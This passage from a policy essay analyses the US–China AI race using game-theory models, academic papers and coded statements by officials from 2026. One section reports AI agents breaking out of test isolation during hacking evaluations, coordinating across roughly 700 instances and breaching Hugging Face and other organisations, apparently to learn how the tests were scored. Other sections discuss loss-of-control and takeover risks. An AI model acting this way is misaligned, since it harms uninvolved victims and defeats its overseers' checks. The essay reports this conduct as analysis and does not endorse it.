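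- Either country uses AI to gain a military or economic advantage that the other can neither copy nor counter.

A late release from one company is weak evidence about whether either side can still pull ahead. So is first place on one leaderboard, or a gap that changes when the testers change the test.

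## Working out what the race costs and whether winning would repay it

A race that neither country can win is a deadlock only if it also hurts both. Some of the harm has already happened. The rest is only expected, and governments can dismiss it more easily. Losses that fall on companies or bystanders may also never trouble the officials who would have to negotiate.

### Costs already paid

The biggest cost so far is money. On the American side, most of it comes from AI companies and their investors. Tirpitz had to ask the Reichstag for new taxes to build his fleet, but a president doesn't have to ask Congress to pay for a training run. For now, officials can count the spending as growth, but if the returns disappoint, investors will lose a great deal and Washington may have a financial crisis to deal with.

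Chinese companies spend less, but export controls have cost them time. The controls also cost American chipmakers their Chinese customers.

Governments have also given up regulation for the sake of speed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the race. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The US House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. Abiri argues that dropping oversight gains a country very little, because leads disappear within months and clear rules can attract investment, and that it leaves both America and China more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

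If Abiri is right, the lack of rules harms the public, while the companies mostly benefit. But the race doesn't cause all of that harm. Abiri himself says the argument against rules survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight, and they would presumably dislike it without a Chinese rival too. Officials who think the missing rules would have done more harm than good won't count their absence as a loss.

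The clearest harm from AI systems themselves came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package that one of those models made ran on 15 systems.

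The victims had no part in the tests. The developers also suffered, mainly by losing time. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber tests. The US government suffered little, although the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had also probed government websites.

It is unclear how much of this the race caused. A company with no rivals could also set up a test badly, though it would have more time to check it. The 2026 break-ins did too little damage to be the kind of precipice that Zartman and de Soto describe. A government might see them as a narrow escape, but only if it already believed that something much worse could have happened.

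### Costs that people expect

Most of the direct harm the race could do to governments is still in the future. If people lose control of a very capable AI system, the country that built it suffers along with its rival and everyone else. A war over AI would also hurt both governments, and probably third countries that host data centres or make chips.

MAIM-style deterrence would make war more likely if it failed. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to warn rivals that any project aiming at superintelligence will provoke retaliation.

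The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also discuss whether the danger would be greatest in the ambiguous period before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) or in the rapid race itself. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. If the danger comes late, governments may suffer little harm while they still have time to stop.

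Companies and bystanders have borne most of the race's harm so far. The harm that could change a government's choice is uncertain, so whether it does depends on how likely the government thinks that harm is.

### Four games from one example

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country and losing it is worth 0. A catastrophe gives both countries −100. If both hold back, each gets 60. The probability of catastrophe is p if both race and q if only one does. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe.

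The expected payoffs are then:

- Both race: 50(1 − p) − 100p = 50 − 150p for each.
- One races alone: 100(1 − q) − 100q = 100 − 200q for the racer, and −100q for the country that held back.

Different values of p and q produce four different games.

| p, q | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1 | 60 | 80 | 20 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
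| 0.5, 0.1 | 60 | 80 | −25 | −10 | Chicken |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 5 | −30 | Stag hunt |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 60 | 40 | −40 | −30 | Restraint dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing yields 80 rather than 60; if the rival races, it yields 20 rather than −10. Both countries therefore race and get 20 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back.

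In a game of chicken, a country whose rival races does better by giving way (−10) than by racing too (−25). The game has two stable outcomes, and in each, one country races while the other gives way.

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each country would rather hold back if its rival does, because holding back then yields 60 and racing yields 40. But it will race if it expects its rival to race, because racing then yields 5 and holding back yields −30. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back.

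When restraint is dominant, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Neither country needs to trust the other.

Which game the countries are in depends on two comparisons. Restraint is better against a rival that holds back if q is above 0.2, and against a rival that races if p is above (1 + 2q)/3, which is 0.4 when q is 0.1. The second comparison depends on how much danger a country adds by joining the race, so if q is already high, p must be even higher for restraint to be better.

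The change of perception that Zartman describes in *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007) is the move from the first row to the second. Only p changes, from 0.2 to 0.5. The governments have to conclude that two racers are much more dangerous than one, but they can still believe that racing alone would be fairly safe.

Believing that nobody can win would not be enough to produce the same change. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe and two racers always draw. A country will give way only if a draw is worth less to it than losing, which is worth 0. In a soft, self-serving stalemate, a draw is worth more than 0, so both countries will keep racing.

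The result also depends on the value of 60 assigned to mutual restraint. If an agreement were worth only 40, a country would have to believe q was above 0.3 to hold back alongside a restrained rival. If it were worth 80, a q above 0.1 would be enough. A country therefore needs less fear to hold back when the agreement is better.

### When one racer brings the whole danger

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find only two of these games. They imagine two equal countries that each choose between developing AGI carefully and accelerating. Exactly one will develop it first. The winner receives A, and the loser receives B by adopting the technology later. If one country accelerates alone, its careful rival has a chance x of winning, where x is below one half. If either accelerates,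 both lose c because of the added danger, even if the careful country wins.

If a country accelerates while its rival stays careful, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of winning and B the value of losing. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, the cost of accelerating, and in a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game, if c is larger. For example, if A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 30, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when c rises above 30.

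Chicken is ruled out because c is the same whether one country races or two. A country whose rival is accelerating already bears the full cost, so it may as well accelerate too. In the earlier example, p would then equal q, and giving way to a racer would never leave a country better off.

The result depends heavily on this assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations. If two racers do more harm than one, a country will give way once the difference exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B). A second racer probably does add to the danger, because it puts pressure on the first to cut corners and may produce another badly tested system. It could also reduce one danger, since a country that thinks it can win has less reason to bomb its rival's data centres. The net effect is uncertain, but there is no good reason to think it is zero.

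A second version of the model has many rounds. Let r be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime: C if both are careful, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Mutual care is then stable if

((1 − r)/r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

While AGI seems far off, r is close to 1 and whether racing is worthwhile depends on ordinary returns. As AGI appears closer, the prize and the danger matter more. Restraint then becomes harder if governments think the prize outweighs the danger, and easier if they think the danger is greater.

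A government that doubts the risk would set c near zero. Abraham and colleagues' formula then gives a prisoner's dilemma, in which accelerating is the sensible choice. They assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks the same way, so their model does not cover disagreement about c.

### Whether winning would defeat its own purpose

Supporters of racing often say that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and also assume that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating for three reasons.

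The first is war, since rivals might attack a superintelligence project, as MAIM also predicts. The leader could avoid an attack in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing. The leader might keep the project secret, but that is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to have time for safety work.

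Another risk is losing control of the AI. AI would have to improve very fast for one country to get decisively ahead before others adapted, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system able to defeat national armies would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it.

The last danger is that the winner's own political system would not survive. Whoever controlled the AI, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else at home. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory meant to protect democracy could end it.

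Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think imperfect verification could work.

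That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. The stag hunt in the table above has the same structure as the first game, but holding back alone is worse for a country and racing alone is better. A country therefore needs to be about 64% sure that its rival will hold back, whereas in the first game it needs only slight trust.

The argument also relies on states wanting to survive more than they want to win. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Both outcomes threaten American survival equally, so the United States races. If it were sure that China would stop, it would stop too. A government that also wanted dominance might keep racing, because stopping would avoid the danger but also give up the chance of dominance.

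A government that doubted the risk would reject each part of the argument. It could say that its engineers are good enough to keep control and that its rival wouldn't dare attack a nuclear power. Leaders in Beijing might not mind concentrated power, since one party already rules China, though they would have reason to fear whoever operated the system.

Either government could also deny that it was racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish such a race from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they say need not involve one. Much of the present competition is over chips, products and ordinary military uses. A government could accept everything in *The Manhattan Trap* and continue all of this, and it might not notice when it began racing to superintelligence.

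### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how severe a catastrophe must be before self-interest makes a country stop. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Each country chooses to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. When both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

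Take two equal countries, with σ at 0.1 and nothing for the loser. The results follow from the paper's formulas:

- If the rival pauses, racing raises a country's chance of a safe win from 50% to about 69%. It also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to about 12%. Pausing is better once a catastrophe costs more than 1.6 times what the prize is worth.
- If the rival races, pausing cuts the chance of a safe win from about 42% to 18%, but it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. Pausing alone is better only if a catastrophe costs almost nine times the prize.

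Below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and the higher threshold they are in a stag hunt, and above the higher threshold restraint is the dominant strategy. No range produces a game of Chicken here either, because the second country to race adds less than three percentage points of danger.

The result changes when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both behaved alike. It would then pause, even against a racing rival, once the harm from a catastrophe roughly equalled the value of the prize. The follower would keep racing until the harm reached 3.7 times that value. Between those two levels, a cautious leader stops and a desperate follower tries to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If the United States is ahead, this suggests that China could be harder to persuade, even if both fear a catastrophe equally.

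In this model, someone still wins after both countries pause, and does so safely and with the full prize. A permanent ban would be a worse bargain. If it left each country no better off than losing, the loss from a catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times the value of the prize before either would honour the ban. That is the extreme case, since most governments would much prefer the present situation to defeat.

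The 15% figure matters even more. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%, with higher estimates for other disasters such as permanent loss of control. A sceptical government might put the risk at 2% and still expect to gain just as much speed from racing. For that government, honouring a mutual pause would make sense only if a catastrophe were about 18 times as bad as the prize is good, and pausing alone only if it were about 84 times as bad. Extinction may well be that bad, but a government competing with its main rival might not take a 2% chance of it seriously.

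### When each expects the other to go ahead

Some writers think that even complete agreement about the danger would not slow the race. *The Nuclear Fallacy* (Lowy Institute, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing can both understand that the technology is unsafe and still fear the other side's victory more, because both share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy. It calls this situation the "suicide region".

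Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the same idea a mathematical form, so the two are not independent support for it. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost to each country of a catastrophe, and I the investment. S is the share of the value that the loser gets. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

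A country deploys first if leading is better than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same whether the country leads or follows, so it cancels, and the country deploys if V > I/((1 − 2S)π). But deploying has a positive expected value only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). When V is between these two thresholds, a country deploys even though it expects a net loss.

Suppose that π is one half, I is 1 and the loser gets nothing. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V is above 12, but a country will deploy to forestall its rival once V is above 2. If the loss is 100, the first threshold rises to 102 and the second stays at 2. A more harmful catastrophe therefore makes deployment a worse mistake without delaying it. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't attack survives, so the more destructive a war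 would be, the more reason there is not to start one.

The cancellation depends on what a country thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following, assuming that somebody will deploy and that the danger is the same whoever does. He treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun. This leaves mutual restraint out of the comparison, although both countries would prefer it in the suicide region. The model therefore explains why fear of catastrophe won't stop a country that is sure its rival will go ahead, but it doesn't show that the rival must go ahead.

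The other important assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser kept a quarter of the value, the threshold for deploying first would double from 2 to 4. If it kept half, neither country would have any reason to deploy first. As long as Chinese models remain only months behind American ones, second place may still be worth something.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would remain. The 2026 incidents fit this prediction so far. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and the United States tightened its chip controls in November. But the incidents did little lasting damage, so they are a weak test of how governments would respond to a disaster that killed people.

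More fear could even speed up the race. A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to go first. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it is worth D(π_self − π_rival). In the example with a catastrophe cost of 10, a country that puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45% will deploy once V is above 1 instead of 2. Telling both governments that AI is dangerous could have this effect if each hears it as a warning about the other.

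### If only one government doubts the danger

One sceptical government can keep both countries racing. Suppose one government puts p at 0.02 and q at 0.01 in the earlier example. It expects 98 from racing alone and 47 if both race, so it races whatever its rival does. The other government believes both probabilities are 0.3. It would like mutual restraint, but it can see its rival won't hold back, so it races as well.

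If the second government were even more frightened, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.3, it would give way, and the sceptical government would win because it was less worried. Persuading only one government of the danger may therefore help the other.

A sceptic can reasonably object that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. The agents that broke into other companies' computers did so during tests, and their developers found out and changed their procedures. Surveys of researchers record opinions about something that has never happened. But a government that trusts its own engineers also has to trust its rival's, because a failure in either country could harm both. The sceptic can answer that this is another reason to win the race.

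A government like this could still come to value winning less. In the example, an agreement would have to be worth more than 98 to attract it, almost as much as winning. If it concluded that a lead would be short-lived and hard to turn into power, it might value winning at only 55. Racing alone would then give it about 53, and it would prefer the 60 from mutual restraint, provided it trusted its rival to hold back too. It would have moved from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt while still believing that the danger is tiny.

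## Finding out what Washington and Beijing believe

One government that expects to win can keep both countries racing, so it matters what each government expects. Neither has much reason to reveal this openly. A president who boasts of a lead may be reassuring voters, warning a rival or saying what he believes, and his words would be the same in each case.

### Reading a government from outside

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. Signals are words or gestures that a government can produce whether or not they are true. Indices are harder to fake because they depend on what the government wants or can do. A speech is a signal, while a rule that shuts a country's own companies out of a large market, or a decision to move responsibility for a subject from one ministry to another, is closer to an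 index.

Budgets were a good guide to what governments believed before 1914, when the German figures gave Bülow reason to doubt the naval programme. They are less useful for AI because private companies pay for most of the American effort. An outsider might learn from a cut in spending what investors think, but not what the White House believes.

A boast is weak evidence that leaders are confident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that American leaders privately doubt they can win. If confident leaders would boast of their lead 95% of the time and doubtful leaders 80% of the time, hearing a boast should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 27%. If confident leaders would adopt a costly new export control 50% of the time and doubtful leaders 20% of the time, seeing the control should lower the estimate from 30% to about 15%.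 An admission of doubt would be far more informative. If doubtful leaders would make one 10% of the time and confident leaders 1% of the time, a single admission should raise the estimate from 30% to about 81%.

The export control is weaker evidence of what a government believes than the arithmetic suggests, because a government that had given up on winning might still adopt one to trade away in negotiations.

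Unofficial sources can help, but they require the same careful reading. A scholar at a Chinese state university may be floating an idea for officials or giving a personal opinion. American think tanks often try to change the government's mind, so their publications can show what they fear the government believes.

When two governments publish separate accounts of the same meeting, the differences are often the best available evidence of what each believes. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the American and Chinese accounts of President Donald Trump's visit to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in May 2026. Both governments claimed to have made relations more stable, but Washington stressed the deals it had made and Beijing a doctrine. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

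### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

An official who calls AI risky has not said that the race is deadlocked. To keep such things apart, an analyst can check each dated statement for four beliefs:

1. The technology is dangerous.
2. We cannot win, or not at a cost we would accept.
3. Carrying on hurts us.
4. The other side would deal.

Zartman's hurting stalemate consists of a side's beliefs that it cannot win and that carrying on hurts it. The belief that the other side would make a deal is part of what he calls a "way out". Danger is not part of his definition, although it can be a reason to think that the race hurts. It can also be a reason to speed up, as with the saviour premium that Tan describes.

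The scheme needs a few rules if two people are to code the same speech alike:

- Mark each belief as voiced, denied or absent. A speaker who never mentions a belief has not denied it.
- Don't count "we are ahead" as a denial that we cannot win, since a lead need not be decisive.
- Note whose AI the speaker calls dangerous.
- Note what kind of deal the speaker has in mind. Agreeing to report accidents is very different from agreeing to slow down.
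- Don't confuse a refusal to deal with a belief that the other side would refuse.

### The talks from May to November 2026

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China announced that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on governing AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both countries feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

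On the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met a Chinese delegation led by Vice Premier He Lifeng for an eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade-talks mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but economic officials were now in charge.

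Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would meet again by November to discuss risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry announced both in a list of eight points of agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on the channel in the talks before the summit. Separately, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

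So the governments agreed on the arrangements but described their purpose differently. According to China's account of the presidents' talks, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China wanted this too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that remark alongside Xi's call at the White House to keep AI under human control at all times.

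They also differed over the term "super intelligence". This is Trump's name for AI in general, so in American texts from this period it doesn't mean AI far more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept writing "artificial intelligence", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* shows. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The dispute is trivial in itself, but it shows that an American claim about what Xi agreed to may go further than Beijing will confirm.

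Neither government explained what would count as an incident, but several specialists suggested answers to VOA. Paul Triolo thought one likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons.

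Bessent described the American aims most fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The US government tightened its chip controls six days later.

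Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In one version of his account, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another, no *major* military operation should begin without a person involved. A drone that picked its own target during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

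The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed his statement beside Bessent's version. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a longer summary of the Chinese text, covers Taiwan, trade and AI but mentions no agreement about weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding.

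That makes it weaker in form than an earlier, narrower agreement. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Outsiders know of the broader Shenzhen understanding only from an American official's interview. It may be real, since leaders sometimes agree on things privately, but neither side could easily hold the other to it.

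By late November the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which beliefs the leaders voice

On 26 September, as soon as Xi had left, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" in the AI race, that it led by at least a year and perhaps two, and that he did not want to open up American AI to China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

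At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, he called AI almost entirely good but with "some bad elements", and rejected any "globalist regulation". He told Fox News that month that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, though not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". At the White House on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" with China, then added that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026) collects several of these remarks in *Bessent*.

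Chinese statements about winning are less direct. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that a fair relationship meant rejecting zero-sum games and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026) reports that he also said safe AI was crucial to humanity's future and that nobody could achieve it unless China and the United States cooperated.

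Coded by the four beliefs, the main statements look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Dangerous | Cannot win | Hurts us | Other side would deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September | Xi | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| 26 September | Trump | Absent | Absent, but claims a long lead | Absent | Absent |
| 26 September | Wang | Voiced | Absent | Only as a complaint about US policy | Voiced, on preventing misuse |
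| 10 November | Bessent | Voiced | Absent | Absent | Voiced, on testing and alerts |
| 19 November | Xi | Voiced | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| 18–20 November | Trump | Voiced, mildly | Denied | Absent | Voiced, on moderate safety rules |
| 20 November | Bessent | Voiced, mostly of Chinese models | Absent, but says the US must stay ahead | Absent | Voiced, on military decisions |

Both governments say that AI can be dangerous, and both say or imply that the other would accept some kind of deal. Nobody on either side says that their country cannot win or that its own effort is hurting it.

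Trump's remark about trillions of dollars is the opposite of the belief about harm, because he attributed the cost to regulation and none to the race. Wang came closer to describing harm when he complained that some Americans stretch the idea of national security to hold down Chinese companies. But he treated this as an American policy that Washington should drop, and did not hint that China might gain by doing less itself.

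Wang's phrase about absolute advantage is the closest the Chinese statements come to renouncing the goal of winning. But he may have been describing China's real aims, criticising American chip controls, or asking for a rule that suits a country in second place, since a ban on seeking absolute advantage would bind the leader first. He was speaking to Americans as well as to his own public. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which gave his full definition, ran in the Los Angeles Times as part of China Watch, a supplement that the state-owned China Daily produces for foreign readers.

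The American claims about the lead also need some discounting. Trump's claim of "at least a year" is longer than the eight months that CAISI, part of his own government, measured in the spring. He may have been thinking of unreleased systems, or he may have wanted a reason for refusing to share. Bessent said, more modestly, that the United States was "obviously" ahead and had to stay there, which he could believe even if he thought the lead would never be decisive.

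Bessent's remarks on Chinese models illustrate how the belief that AI is dangerous can encourage countries to race. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from these models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. On this view, American leadership becomes more valuable as AI becomes more dangerous.

When both sides fear accidents and think the other is willing to talk, but at least one still hopes to win, they are likely to agree on how to handle accidents without limiting the pace of development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The agreements of 2026 are therefore poor evidence that either government recognises a deadlock, though they give officials practice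 in dealing with each other.

Someone in power may privately doubt that the race can be won. The public record would look much the same if they did, except that the November chip rule would be harder to explain. A government that had quietly given up on a decisive lead could still want the rule as leverage in negotiations or to avoid falling behind. An offer from Washington to relax the rule in return for something unrelated to trade would be a better sign that it recognised the deadlock.

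### Who in each government would have to believe it

Bessent, the US official who talks to China about AI, is also one of those restricting its access to chips. He leads on relations with Beijing, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint. He had recently criticised Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, for leaving Megaspeed International off a trade blacklist. When CNBC asked about disagreements in the cabinet, he replied that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

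This arrangement makes a simple division into doves and hawks misleading. The arrangement could help a negotiation, because the negotiator would understand the most valuable thing he had to offer. It could also mean that the White House wanted stricter controls than Commerce was likely to write. Either way, a change in Bessent's beliefs would matter more than a change in the State Department's.

The armed forces may be harder to persuade. On 30 September, five days after the summit ended, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The plan need not conflict with the Shenzhen understanding, but it gives one more institution a stake in the technology. The 2026 National Defense Strategy, however, holds that a "decent peace" acceptable to both countries is possible. This expresses a belief that China would make a deal,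 though it concerns the whole relationship and not AI in particular.

Two critics on the right call that claim unsupported in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while America obeys the rules, and because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down. They advise America to deny China chips and develop AI as fast as possible.

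The argument about being behind is plausible, but a country that expects to lose a race and would like it to stop might also negotiate sincerely. The argument about cheating is stronger, and reassuring speeches can't answer it, because a government that meant to cheat would make the same speeches. Anyone who accepts the argument about cheating has rejected the fourth belief, and would keep rejecting it even after concluding that the United States could not win.

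The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research organisation, took a milder line before the September summit, urging the administration to protect its leverage and avoid strategic concessions. By contrast, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She had no power over the talks, but a president who wanted a deal might one day need the support of members of Congress like her.

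Divisions in Beijing are harder to see. Xi's ministers repeat his phrase about human control, which may show that they agree with it or only that they follow instructions. The commerce ministry's account of the September dialogue was too bland to code for any of the four beliefs. Fudan University's centre for AI governance, commenting on the May summit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation with the Americans promising (Fudan University, 2026), which matched what the government was saying at the time.

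Chinese state media and commentators, however, said Trump wanted AI talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. They pointed to partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, and argued that tighter American controls would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. If Chinese leaders believe this, they expect their position to improve with time and have no reason to think the race is deadlocked. They would also read an American offer to slow down as proof that pressure was working.

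Little is known about what Chinese commanders think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Human involvement could get in the way of that aim. Stedman's work on Rhodesia suggests that the army's view of the race will matter a great deal, but no Chinese officer has visibly taken part in the AI dialogue.

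### Whether China is racing at all

All of this assumes that both countries are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questioned that in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI or superintelligence before the United States, that Chinese policy put more weight on using AI throughout the economy, and that American talk of a race could cause one.

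Chinese policy gives his view considerable support. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but none for building superintelligence. The open release of many of China's best models also fits his view. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement about superintelligence in 2026.

One reply is that Chinese companies are racing even if Beijing isn't. DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company ultimately aimed at superintelligence. Officials have encouraged such companies to move to Chinese chips, and a government can end up in a race by helping its companies grow, without deciding to enter one.

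Another reply is that a country this far behind on chips would spread its computing power across many uses, copy the leader and speak warmly of cooperation whether or not it hoped to win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent disagrees about hardware, and said in November that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American H200 chips they could still buy, because China wanted to build its own. A country that turns down better chips now to become independent later is planning for a long competition, though not necessarily a race to superintelligence.

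On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing has not organised a national effort to build superintelligence first. It is much less clear that Beijing wouldn't start one if it came to think superintelligence was close, or that the Americans were about to get it.

If China isn't racing for a decisive lead, it can't recognise that it is stuck in the attempt, so whether its leaders believe "we cannot win" would be the wrong question. They might already expect to be second for some years and see little harm in that, as long as they stay close and can make their own chips. In that case, fear of a stalemate would not lead them to negotiate, but an attractive offer might, as Zartman's idea of a mutually enticing opportunity suggests. So might the fear that an American project would escape everyone's control.

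It would then be more urgent to change minds in Washington. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States races only because it fears that China will build superintelligence if it stops. An American government that believed Ó hÉigeartaigh would have less reason to fear stopping. But if he was wrong, it would give up its lead to a rival that had been trying to build superintelligence all along. American officials are unlikely to take that risk based on Chinese policy documents, which were written partly for them to read.

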